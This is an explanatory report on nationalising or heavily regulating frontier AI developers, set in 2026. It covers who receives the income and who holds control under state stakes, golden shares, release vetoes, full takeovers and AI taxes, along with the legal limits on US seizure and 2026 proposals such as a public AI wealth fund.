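# Who gets the benefits of AI under nationalisation or heavy regulation, and the cost of depending on a foreign government

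## Nationalisation, regulation and the present position of AI companies

Nationalisation is the transfer of a private company or its assets to state ownership, with or without payment to the former owners. Governments have mostly nationalised railways, banks, power companies and oil fields, usually to steer an industry they thought vital or to collect its profits. Occasionally they have done it as punishment, as when France seized the car-maker Renault in 1945 because its owners had collaborated with the Nazi occupiers.

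The idea has since reached artificial intelligence (AI), where a few companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable models. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted in a widely read essay that the US government would end up running this work itself.

Most people who now talk about nationalising AI mean something milder than state ownership. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, counts equity stakes, subsidies, export controls and national-security vetoes as its first stages, and concludes that the nationalisation of AI has already begun. By that definition, most of the world's arms manufacturers would also be partly nationalised, so it is clearer to keep the word for state ownership. Soft nationalisation is growing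 state control over companies that stay privately owned. Heavy regulation means binding rules on who may build, sell or use AI, at what price and with whose permission, without state ownership. A strict licensing law would count as both, but soft nationalisation can also work through contracts, share purchases or private pressure on a single company, without any general rule.

### From private firm to state project

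Several arrangements lie between a company that the state leaves alone and a laboratory that the state runs. In rising order of public ownership they are:

- Private firm: owners and managers decide what to build and sell, under the same tax, competition and liability law as any other business.
- Reporting duties: the company must tell the government about its work. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, to demand safety-test results and details of large computing clusters from the developers of powerful models, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* President Trump revoked Biden's order in 2025.
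- Release permission: the company may not put a model on the market until officials agree. China comes closer to this than the United States does, since it requires developers to file and register models. A US executive order of June 2026 rejected licensing and set up a voluntary 30-day channel through which developers can show the government a model before release.
- Minority stake: the state owns some of the shares, as Washington does at the chipmaker Intel. India may take a small stake in Sarvam AI, a domestic developer that has had public support, according to reports that Kalash cites.
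- Golden share: a small or nominal holding that carries special powers. The US government acquired one in U.S. Steel in 2025 and can veto some of the company's decisions.
- Majority ownership: the state holds most of the votes, so it can appoint the directors and set the strategy. Nationalisation in the strict sense usually starts here.
- State project: the government directs the work itself with public money, as the United States did in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

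The options on this list that give a government more ownership do not always give it more control. A share normally carries income rights, which entitle the holder to part of the company's profits and any rise in its value, and control rights, which give the holder a say in what the company builds, who may use it and on what terms. Companies can separate the two, and some do. The US government is Intel's biggest shareholder, but Intel's filing describes the holding as passive, with no board seat and no governance or information rights, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*. A licensing office that owned no shares could keep a new model off the market, which is much more power than Washington formally has over Intel's products.

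### Who receives the benefits today

Profits and share value go to the owners, but OpenAI has no profits yet. It took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, excluding $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, which cites the US broadcaster CNBC. Investors, who expect profits later, still valued the company at $1.25 trillion in November.

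The gains at Anthropic are easier to trace, because it sold shares on the stock market in November. At the offer price of $83 a share, Amazon's stake of close to 11 per cent was worth about $159 billion, and the nearly 10 per cent held by Alphabet, Google's parent company, was worth about $149 billion. Both hold non-voting shares. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president, each own 1.3 per cent, worth nearly $20 billion. These figures, from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026), are paper values that change with the share price.

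Some owners are foreign. A group from the United Arab Emirates joined OpenAI's latest funding round, and in February Humain, a state-backed Saudi company, invested $3 billion in Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, as part of a $20 billion round. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that Humain's stake was due to convert into shares in Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, after xAI and SpaceX merged. So the Saudi state has a financial interest in an American frontier developer, but as far as public reports show, the US government does not.

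Users receive the services, and most of them pay nothing. ChatGPT has about 100 million paying users, who make up 8.5 per cent of those active each week, implying a weekly total of roughly 1.2 billion across much of the world. OpenAI spends more than it earns, so its investors are in effect covering part of the cost of the service. Users are probably the widest group of beneficiaries, though revenue is a poor measure of what a free service is worth to them, and the arrangement could change if investors become unwilling to keep funding the losses.

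AI companies bring in less tax than their valuations might suggest, because a tax on profits yields little from a company that makes losses, and a tax on capital gains is generally not due until the owner sells. For now the US Treasury can expect more from the wages of well-paid staff and from profitable suppliers such as Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI companies use. A January 2026 rule also gives the government a share of the proceeds from certain AI chips sold to China, an estimated 15 to 20 per cent according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026). This has probably raised little so far. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, but none had shipped as of that month, and Nvidia has since halted shipments to China of the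 H200, the chip at the centre of the policy.

The government of the country where an AI developer is based gains military and diplomatic advantages without needing to own shares in the company. In June 2026, press reports described how the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence agency, was using Anthropic's Mythos model to find weaknesses in Chinese networks. Washington can also use its power to decide which countries may buy advanced chips as a bargaining tool. But a supplier can restrict how the government uses its models. Earlier in the year, Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed because the company would not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Cairo Review treats that clash as the sort of dispute that makes nationalisation plausible.

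### The position in December 2026

The leading American developers are all in private hands. Anthropic became publicly traded on 19 November, so anyone can buy its shares, but it is not publicly owned. The sale valued the company at $1.5 trillion and was the largest initial public offering on record, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. It closed a day later with 1.127 billion shares sold, worth about $93.5 billion at the offer price (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI is unlisted and does not plan to go public until 2027. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, listed in June.

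In China, too, the best-known AI developers are companies rather than ministries, and DeepSeek was close to raising $12 billion from investors in October. The Cairo Review calls the Chinese approach "state steering". Officials shape what companies do through registration rules, public purchasing and the allocation of computing power. They have avoided outright takeovers, partly because they fear driving away the engineers who make the companies valuable.

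The US government has taken stakes in chipmakers but, it seems, not in the frontier AI developers. It has acquired shares in 41 companies during Trump's second term, according to a count by the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, reported in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Many of these companies are in mining and critical minerals. The holdings closest to AI are about 10 per cent of Intel and about 2 per cent of GlobalFoundries, both chipmakers. The government paid $8.9 billion for its Intel stake, using grants and other support it had already awarded but not yet paid out. By April 2026 the stake was worth $36 billion, a paper gain of $27 billion, according to The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake* (2026).

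Intel does not appear to have agreed freely to the government's stake. *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) describes board papers revealed in a shareholder lawsuit. According to these papers, a Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", and the board heard that a refusal would have consequences. The papers give only Intel's side, and the full meeting notes remain sealed at the company's request. Trump says he suggested the stake and Intel's chief executive agreed.

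The government may take a stake in Nvidia next. Trump told the New York Post in November that it was "probably not too late" for the government to own part of the company, and White House officials have since said that people should take the idea seriously. By the start of December he had not raised it with Nvidia, and it is unclear how the government would acquire a stake, since Nvidia has received no grants comparable to Intel's that the government could convert into shares. Trump already has influence at the company. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November over a scandal that involved national security, and the board took him back eleven days later after pressure from Trump and Vice President JD Vance, although the government owned no shares.

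Government stakes in the frontier developers themselves are still only proposals. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has reportedly suggested that each leading company give a 5 per cent stake to a US fund (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, citing the Financial Times). Outright takeover has gone no further than a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, which mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in the event of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability).

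Washington's hold over what the developers do is looser than a licence but tighter than it was a year ago. The channel for early access is voluntary, although in June the government did bring about a temporary restriction on one of Anthropic's models. In late September the heads of the main companies signed an accord with Trump, who called it morally binding, and promised internal controls and outside auditors. In October he set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Company representatives have since met officials and undertaken to have the internal teams and auditors in place by the end of the year. They want an independent committee to hold its first meeting by 31 January 2027 and judge whether they are keeping to the accord,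 according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026)

The midterm elections of 3 November may change some of this. Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House of Representatives and 56 to 44 in the Senate, and the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. Investigations are the most certain result, because committee chairs can issue subpoenas without Republican votes. Democrats have signalled that they will look at the Nvidia affair, chip exports and how AI companies disclose safety incidents. The government's shareholdings are also a likely target. Tad DeHaven, a policy analyst at Cato, told CBS News that the administration had built its portfolio without legislation, and some Democrats had already asked for documents on the mining deals.

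New laws will be harder to pass because most major bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, the procedure by which a minority can block a vote (Hindustan Times, *Trump's tariffs, healthcare cuts face fresh scrutiny after Democrats' election sweep*, 2026). The Democrats are four votes short of 60, and their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, sidestepped a question about abolishing the filibuster (Murray and Miranda, *After landslide win, Democrats now pressed to deliver on promises*). Trump has also threatened vetoes, which take a two-thirds vote in each house to override.

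Democrats also disagree among themselves. *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* (Bracy, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to curb the development of superintelligence and halt the building of new data centres, while Representative Scott Peters, a moderate, finds the party's discussion of AI populist and short on fact. Measures with some Republican support are more likely to become law. One would tighten limits on chip sales to China, and leaders of both parties in the House want to attach it to the annual defence bill. Another is the FRONTIER Act. Its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it to widen the reporting of safety incidents and to require audits where AI systems help to build their successors, but her Republican co-author has not accepted the changes. Either measure would add regulation without changing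 who owns AI companies. State governments could act sooner, since Democrats will now hold 30 governorships and took full control of six more states.

The United States and China can decide how far to own, direct or tax frontier developers subject to their own laws. Most countries have no such developer, so they have to decide how much to rely on a supplier subject to another government's laws, and what they would pay or give up to rely on it less.

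## Income and control: what changes hands when a state takes over a company

A government gets a different mix of money and control depending on whether it buys, directs or taxes an AI company. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986), the standard economic account of this control, defines ownership by control and treats payment as a separate matter. Washington's passive stake in Intel does not give it this control.

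### Who decides what the contract leaves out

A contract sets out specific rights, but it can't cover every situation, so someone has to decide whatever it leaves open. Grossman and Hart call that power the residual rights of control, and in their theory the owner of an asset is whoever holds those rights over it. In their example, a publisher orders a fixed number of copies from a printer and then learns that a second print run would be profitable. If the contract doesn't cover a second run, the owner of the printing press decides whether there will be one.

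The form of payment can stay the same when ownership changes. In the eighteenth century, much shoemaking moved from workers' homes to factories. Employers could pay by the piece in either place, but in the factory they also owned the machines.

Income rights are fairly easy to write into a contract or tax law, because 5 per cent of profits means much the same thing every year, apart from accounting disputes. The power to decide what happens in unforeseen events is much harder to secure through individual contract clauses, and AI produces many such events. In June 2026 the US government secured a temporary restriction on Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, because it believed that someone had found a way round the model's safeguards. Anthropic said the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. According to The Cairo Review, officials and companies seem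 to have improvised the decision, and it is still unclear who has the authority to hold back a model.

Anthropic owned the model, so by Grossman and Hart's definition the decision was Anthropic's, but the government got its way for a time. Amazon Web Services, which hosts Anthropic's models, reportedly warned officials. Its role as a computing supplier seems to have mattered more here than its parent Amazon's non-voting shares in Anthropic.

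Grossman and Hart built a two-stage model to explain why it matters who holds residual rights. In the first stage, each manager makes investments that no contract can specify, such as the effort of setting up a well-run firm. In the second, when a decision comes up that the contract did not cover, the owner of the asset may make it alone, although the two sides can still negotiate a new deal.

Suppose a second print run would bring the publisher $100,000 and cost the printer $40,000, leaving a gain of $60,000. If the printer owns the press, it can refuse until the publisher agrees to split the gain, and each might get $30,000. If the publisher owns the press, it can order the run and keep the $60,000. The run goes ahead either way, but a publisher who expects $60,000 rather than $30,000 will work harder to find books that sell, and a printer who expects only wages will put less into keeping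 the presses fast and reliable.

Like a publisher that buys the press it uses, a state that took over an AI developer would no longer have to bargain when it wanted something new, and the people who build the models would have less reason to invest effort or money that the contract does not reward. The state could not restore that incentive by promising to interfere only when it would help. The residual rights that come with ownership are by definition the powers that nobody could describe beforehand, so no court could enforce the promise.

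The model fits a government imperfectly. In the model, each manager keeps the full return from his own firm, whereas officials do not personally keep the gains of a state company. The model also covers only a single interaction, but a state that expects to deal with an industry for decades has some reason to protect its reputation.

### Six arrangements compared

A windfall tax, one of the options below, is an extra tax on profits above the level the government considers normal. Ordinary taxes apply in every row as long as the company stays private.

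| Arrangement | Who gets the income | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Non-voting 5% stake | The state gets 5% of any dividends and of any rise in value; the other shareholders get the rest | The existing owners and managers |
| Windfall tax | The state gets part of the profits above a set level, and nothing in a year of losses | The existing owners and managers |
| Golden share in U.S. Steel | Nippon Steel, the private owner | Nippon Steel, unless the President uses a veto on one of the listed subjects |
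| Chinese special management share | A state fund has a claim on about 1% of one subsidiary; the other owners have the rest | The existing managers, alongside a state-appointed director with special powers, mainly over content |
| Release veto | The existing owners | The state decides whether a model goes on the market; the owners decide everything else |
| Full takeover | The state, once it has paid any compensation | The state |

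The 5 per cent stakes that Sam Altman has reportedly suggested would belong in the top row if the shares carried no votes. A state with only non-voting shares has to accept the managers' decisions, including one to pay no dividends for years.

A state that controls a company but gets only tax from it bears little of the financial cost of its decisions. If officials hold back a model for six months, the owners lose six months of sales and the Treasury loses only the tax on them. That could make officials too ready to refuse a release, but it could also let them judge safety without considering revenue. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how much political trouble a refusal causes.

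### Golden shares in the United States and China

Nippon Steel, a Japanese company, agreed to buy U.S. Steel in December 2023. Biden blocked the purchase on national-security grounds, but Trump allowed it in June 2025 after the companies accepted conditions. One condition gave the government a single share of a new class, which it cannot sell or transfer. According to a memo by the law firm Cravath that draws on press reports, the share "confers no economic benefit", so it gives the government no income. Trump had suggested that it gave the American people a 51 per cent stake, as The Sun (Malaysia) recounts in *Golden share in US Steel could scare off foreign investors*.

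The share does give the government considerable power. *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, an article in the Harvard Law Review, lists the main vetoes. The government can stop U.S. Steel from moving its headquarters, sending jobs abroad, buying competitors, closing or idling existing plants, or cutting the $11 billion of investment that Nippon Steel promised. It can also appoint one director, and the rights have no end date.

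These powers are also tied to the President personally to an unusual degree. In his *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (2025), Trump wrote that he himself held the share. He delegated the vetoes to an under secretary of commerce and chose a Commerce Department lawyer as the director. The terms call this director independent, which evidently means independent of the company. Under later presidents, the Treasury and Commerce departments would hold the powers, according to Spotlight PA (2025).

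The government used the arrangement within three months. In September 2025 U.S. Steel announced that it would stop processing steel at its works in Granite City, Illinois, which put 800 jobs at risk. It reversed the decision after what the White House, as quoted by Transport Topics (2025), called "the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority". The government thus got its way without formally using its veto. U.S. Steel kept paying for a plant it had wanted to idle, at no cost to the government.

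However, a veto only lets the government block decisions, so it could keep Granite City open but could not order a new product or a lower price. The Harvard Law Review article describes the veto's flexibility as an advantage, because the company can try to talk officials out of using it, which it could not do with a flat prohibition. The article also quotes Sarah Bauerle Danzman, writing for the Atlantic Council, who thinks the government's options for enforcing the terms are relatively weak. A golden share in an AI developer would need its own list of decisions the government could veto, perhaps including a sale of the company, the publication of a model's parameters or the choice of foreign customers. The owners would keep control of any decision left off the list.

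China's version includes a small amount of real equity. In 2016 its media regulator advised state groups taking "special management shares" to demand at least 1 per cent, a board seat and the right to review content, according to The Irish Times' *China moves to take golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent units* (2023). In April 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1 per cent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and Wu Shugang, a government official, joined the subsidiary's board (registry record in the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government takes minority stake, board seat in TikTok owner*). According to a GW Law student brief, the state's director has the right to chair a content safety committee, and the fund can veto the appointment or dismissal of the editor-in-chief of Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart.

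The social network Weibo has a similar arrangement. According to its stock-exchange filing, a state-linked firm owns 1 per cent of a subsidiary called Weimeng, and four employees own the other 99 per cent under contracts with the group that cover their votes, among other things (Weibo). The 1 per cent stake gives the state one of three directors and a veto over certain matters, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"Securing Shares and Appointing Directors"*, which relays the Wall Street Journal. Because these holdings are in subsidiaries rather than the parent groups, the state's claim on income is even smaller than 1 per cent suggests.

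DeepSeek may have taken the separation further when it first raised outside money in June 2026. Private investors reportedly had to keep their money in for five years and got no votes, while the state's AI industry fund invested directly, with votes and no minimum holding period. These terms come from stol.it's *DeepSeek sammelt bei erster Finanzierungsrunde Milliarden ein*, which draws on Reuters, and Reuters could not verify them independently. The newsletter CIW's *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* puts the state fund's contribution at about 1 billion yuan out of 51 billion. Tencent, a private investor, put in ten times as much.

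By CIW's figures, a state fund bought roughly a quarter of 1 per cent of DeepSeek. The founder, Liang Wenfeng, still controls about 84 per cent, so the fund cannot outvote him, and the practical value of its stake is probably access and information. State-backed institutions also joined a larger round in October, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*.

### When ownership makes no difference

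In 1987 the economists David Sappington and Joseph Stiglitz proved that, under ideal conditions, a government can get everything it wants from a private producer, so it gains nothing by owning the producer. They called this result the fundamental privatisation theorem.

In the proof, the government auctions the right to be the producer and promises to pay the winner exactly what the output is worth to the public, which can include extra weight for poorer users. If V(Q) is the public value of a quantity Q and C(Q) is the cost of making it, the winner earns V(Q) − C(Q), so it picks the quantity that a perfectly public-spirited state would have picked. Competition pushes the bids up until they equal the profit the winner expects.

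Suppose a service is worth $100 million to the public, and the government will pay a private producer that amount to provide it. Providing it will cost either $40 million or $80 million, with equal odds, and the producer will learn which only after winning the contract. The expected profit is $40 million, so rival bidders offer that much for the contract. The government collects $40 million and later pays out $100 million, a net cost of $60 million, which is also what running the service itself would have cost on average. The private owner earns no more than a normal return on average, and the rent (income above what is needed to keep a resource in its present use) goes to the state.

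The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, recommends treating a theorem of this kind as a checklist and looking at what happens where its assumptions fail. For frontier AI most of them do:

- Several bidders compete without colluding, and all know about equally much. Only a handful of companies can train frontier models, and each knows far more about its own systems than its rivals or the government do. A bidder with private knowledge can keep part of the rent.
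- Bidders do not mind risk and can pay in advance. Even Anthropic's record share sale raised only some 6 per cent of the company's valuation. It is hard to see who could pay a government the whole expected profit of a frontier developer up front.
- The government can measure the output and knows what it is worth. The Volokh Conspiracy's example of a service that meets this condition is the post, because an official can check it by sending test letters. Nobody has an agreed figure for the public value of a free chatbot, or for the harm from a model that helps hackers, so the government could not write the payment formula.
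- The contract covers every situation that may arise. The argument over Fable 5 concerned a weakness that came to light after release, and no rule settled who should weigh it.
- The government keeps its promises once the company has spent its money. Intel won its grants on one set of terms, and the government then turned them into a shareholding. A developer that expects similar treatment will invest less in the first place.

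Ownership would therefore affect what a frontier developer builds, as well as who collects the profits. Sappington and Stiglitz concluded that the main difference between public and private ownership is that a government can intervene more easily when it owns the producer than when it has to renegotiate with a private firm. Easier intervention does not by itself make state ownership better. Ministers would find it just as hard to measure the value of a model made by a state laboratory, and the laboratory's scientists would still know more than the ministers did. Grossman and Hart also worried that an owner who can step in at any time weakens the incentives of the people who do the work.

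### Paying the former owners

If the state pays full price for a company worth $852 billion, about two-thirds of OpenAI's valuation in November 2026, the former owners give up their shares and receive cash equal to the value of the profits investors expected. The public is no richer, because it has paid what the company is worth, but it now controls the company and carries the risk.

If the company's value later doubles to $1,704 billion, the public is $852 billion ahead. If it halves to $426 billion, the public has lost $426 billion. The gain is twice the size of the loss, which can make the purchase look like a good bet, but the price already reflects the odds. If these were the only two possible outcomes and the price were fair, leaving interest aside, the chance of doubling would have to be one in three:

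(1/3 × $1,704 billion) + (2/3 × $426 billion) = $852 billion

The average gain is zero. A government that expects to gain more must believe either that it knows something investors do not or that its control will make the company more valuable.

Buying at a different price shifts the result, as the following sums show. They leave out interest.

| Price the state pays | Position on the first day | If the value doubles | If the value halves |
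|---|---|---|---|
| $1,193 billion (40% above market) | $341 billion loss | $511 billion gain | $767 billion loss |
| $852 billion (market value) | No gain or loss | $852 billion gain | $426 billion loss |
| $426 billion (half of market value) | $426 billion gain | $1,278 billion gain | No gain or loss |

The top row is included because buyers usually have to offer more than the market price to gain control by agreement. Nippon Steel's offer for U.S. Steel was 40 per cent above the market price. If a state paid the same premium, the shares it bought would have to rise in value by 40 per cent before the public broke even.

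A takeover at half price moves $426 billion from the former owners to the public on the first day, but creates no new wealth. Those owners would include rich founders and foreign governments, as well as employees and ordinary savers with pension funds. The lasting cost would come from investors in other companies, who would see that the state might take over their companies too once they had invested. They would ask for higher returns or put their money in another country. The size of this effect for AI is uncertain because no government has seized a frontier developer.

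If the state borrowed $852 billion at 4 per cent to buy the company, it would owe about $34 billion a year in interest. A loss-making company could not cover that, so the state would have to pay both the interest and the company's losses.

When a state takes over a company with full compensation, taxpayers also take on the losses from public-interest decisions, such as cutting prices or holding back a risky model, that make the company less valuable. If the state held back the same model under a release veto, the private owners would bear the loss. A government that wants a share of a company's gains without risking these losses can take warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. CBS News reports that the US Energy Department agreed to defer loan payments from the mining company Lithium Americas in return for warrants over 5 per cent of the company. Warrants become worthless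 if the shares do badly, but the government never has to buy the shares.

### US legal limits on seizure

The half-price takeover would probably be unlawful in the United States without the owners' consent. The Takings Clause of the Constitution's Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation". Courts normally interpret just compensation as fair market value, which is what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller, so the government would not usually owe the premium in the top row of the table. Courts also try to ignore changes in value caused by the takeover plan itself, which makes it harder for officials to talk a company's price down before buying it.

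Regulation can count as a taking if it goes far enough, but the courts have made this hard to prove. A licence refusal that delays one product would be unlikely to qualify. A developer would have a stronger claim if an order left it with no profitable use for its models.

The President needs legal authority to take over a company, even if the government pays the right price. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies' presidents kept running the mills under government instructions, so the order transferred control more than ownership. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that Truman had no power to do this. No statute authorised the seizure, and Congress had considered and rejected a similar power five years earlier.

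Lawyers still rely on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in that case. He argued that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against what Congress wants. Under present law, an executive order to seize OpenAI or Anthropic would face much the same objection as Truman's.

The Defense Production Act does not fill this gap. The original 1950 act included a power to requisition property, which Truman's lawyers thought too slow and cumbersome for the steel dispute, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. The act still lets the President pay for new capacity, require companies to put the government's orders ahead of other customers', and demand information, as Biden did from AI developers. A priority order could plausibly give the military priority access to a developer's computing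 capacity, with the company paid as usual. It is much less clear that such an order could make a developer retrain a model or remove its safeguards.

The U.S. Steel golden share came from Section 721 of the same act, which covers foreign purchases of American companies. *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation* argues that the share is legally secure. Courts cannot review the President's finding that a purchase threatens national security. They can review the conditions he attaches, but the government largely defines the threat those conditions must address. Companies can still bring constitutional challenges, for example if officials withhold the unclassified evidence against them.

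But section 721 applies only where there is a foreign buyer or investor. Officials might be able to use it on OpenAI and xAI, which have Gulf investors, because the law covers some minority investments in sensitive technology, though it normally excludes small passive holdings. The article also points out that the government can obtain a golden share only if the company consents. A company may have little real choice when refusing would end a $15 billion deal, and the board papers in the Intel case suggest that officials can apply similar pressure without a foreign buyer.

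Congress could remove most of the doubt about the government's authority by passing a law, as it did in 2008 when it authorised the rescue programme through which the Treasury took stakes in hundreds of banks. If it passed a comparable law for AI developers, court disputes would mainly be about the price. At investors' November 2026 valuation, Anthropic alone would cost about $1.5 trillion.

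## Government stakes, taxes and wealth funds: how much money would reach the state

Under the main American proposals of 2026, companies would give the government shares for free or pay it a new tax. The government would avoid the price of a takeover, and the companies' current owners would bear the cost.

### The proposals of 2026

| Proposal | What the state would get | Who would vote the shares | Who would receive the returns | Position in December 2026 |
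|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senator Bernie Sanders's bill | Half of every large AI company, paid in new shares | A seven-member federal commission | Residents, through payments and public services that Congress approves | Introduced in the Senate, not passed |
| OpenAI's public wealth fund and reported 5% gift | A fund with shares in AI and other companies, perhaps including 5% of each leading developer | The government would get no board seats | Citizens directly | Published idea and reported talks |
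| President Trump's "partnership" | Shares that companies give up voluntarily | Undecided | Public purposes, possibly household dividends | Public statements and preliminary talks |
| Dario Amodei's tax | Taxes on AI companies | Nobody, as the state would hold no shares | Everyone, through a basic income | Proposal only |

Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) on 18 June. The bill would require every large AI company to issue enough new shares to the Treasury to give it 50 per cent of the company. *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique from the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, explains that a company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100. An investor with 10 of the original shares would keep them, but their stake would fall from 10 per cent to 5 per cent.

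The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would apply to many companies besides frontier developers. The U.S. Senate text covers companies with more than $200 million in annual receipts from AI data centres, AI chips and other computing equipment, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10^25 computing operations. Companies that combine AI with other businesses, as Alphabet does, would have to separate the two within 90 days, according to Sanders's summary of the bill.

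The President would choose the commissioners from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, and the Senate would confirm them. The commissioners would vote the shares and appoint as many directors as the votes allowed. The Treasury would receive half of every class of share, so founders could not use special voting shares to outvote it. With half the votes, the commission could block an ordinary resolution, and it would need only one other shareholder's support to pass one. The directors it appointed could put safety, workers or the environment ahead of profit, and the other owners could not sue them for it.

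Each year Congress could spend up to 5 per cent of the fund's average market value, less running costs, on direct payments and on services such as health care and housing. The bill only authorises this spending, and Congress would still have to vote to provide the money. The bill also rules out forced sales of shares to fund the spending, so the cash would have to come from dividends or from sales the commission chose to make.

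A continuing tax on new shares could cause developers more trouble than the original levy. Whenever a company sold shares or paid its staff in them, it would have to give the Treasury an equal number. Suppose the fund owns half of a company worth $1,000 billion, and new investors put in $100 billion. The company is then worth $1,100 billion and the fund's half is worth $550 billion. The fund has gained $50 billion without paying anything. The new investors will insist on $100 billion of shares for their money, so the earlier private owners lose $50 billion.

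Selling shares to raise money would therefore carry a 50 per cent charge. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, according to finanzen.ch's *Anthropic-Aktie als Massstab* (2026). If the fund had already owned half the company, $61 billion of value would have passed to it. Developers could borrow more instead, but OpenAI has no rating from a major credit agency, which makes its debt more expensive.

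In June, Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. The bill will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January, so Sanders would have to introduce it again. A budget procedure called reconciliation lets the Senate pass tax measures with a simple majority instead of 60 votes. But it excludes provisions with little effect on the budget, which could rule out the commission's voting powers. Trump could also veto the bill.

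OpenAI had suggested a public fund two months earlier, in a policy paper released on 6 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). OpenAI calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" on its web page for the paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The fund would hold long-term investments in AI companies and the wider economy, according to The Decoder. AI companies would provide part of the starting money and citizens would receive the returns directly, according to Brave New Coin's *OpenAI calls for New Deal scale policy overhaul*. This fund would probably lose less than Sanders's if AI shares fell, and gain less if they rose sharply, because its investments would be more varied.

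Altman has reportedly suggested a separate and more concrete idea, which is to give the US government a 5 per cent stake in OpenAI. In July, Chivers (2026) wrote in *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake* that the gift could improve the company's relations with the Trump administration and head off a public backlash.

Trump has spoken about public stakes but has not published a plan. On 5 June he told reporters that the public could have "a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Reuters columnist Mike Dolan describes preliminary talks between officials and AI companies about the companies voluntarily giving up shares. Vice President JD Vance has said that Trump prefers "pre-distribution" to cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50 percent public ownership*. The term usually means spreading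 ownership of assets before they produce income, rather than taxing the income and sharing it out later.

By the autumn Trump was talking about a stake in Nvidia instead. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, argued against the idea, saying Nvidia does not need government aid, according to Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026).

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) funded by taxes on AI companies, according to Chivers. How much this would raise depends on what the government taxed. A profits tax would currently collect nothing from OpenAI, which is losing money, but a revenue tax would. OpenAI expects revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026). On those forecasts, a 5 per cent revenue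 tax, for example, would increase OpenAI's losses and raise $1.75 billion in 2026, or about $5 for each US resident, and $5.25 billion in 2027, or about $15 each.

The state could also raise money by selling its shares years before a profits tax brought in much, because share prices rise as soon as investors expect higher profits. A tax does not require the state to hold or value any shares, but the companies can lobby a later Congress to cut the rate. That Congress could also sell the shares, though the state would receive the proceeds.

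### The Intel stake

The US government committed $8.9 billion for a tenth of Intel in August 2025. Of that, $5.7 billion came from unpaid grants under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, and $3.2 billion came from a programme called Secure Enclave, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026).

The government got the shares without spending more than it had already planned to give Intel in grants. Intel's other shareholders bore the cost, because the company issued new shares in return for money it already expected to receive.

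In a June 2026 column for Reuters, Dolan valued the US government's stake in Intel at $50 billion, after the company's share price rose fivefold. Subtracting the $8.9 billion the government invested leaves a paper gain of about $41 billion, or $120 for each of roughly 341 million US residents. The stake was worth $36 billion in April, so it gained $14 billion in two months and could lose that as quickly.

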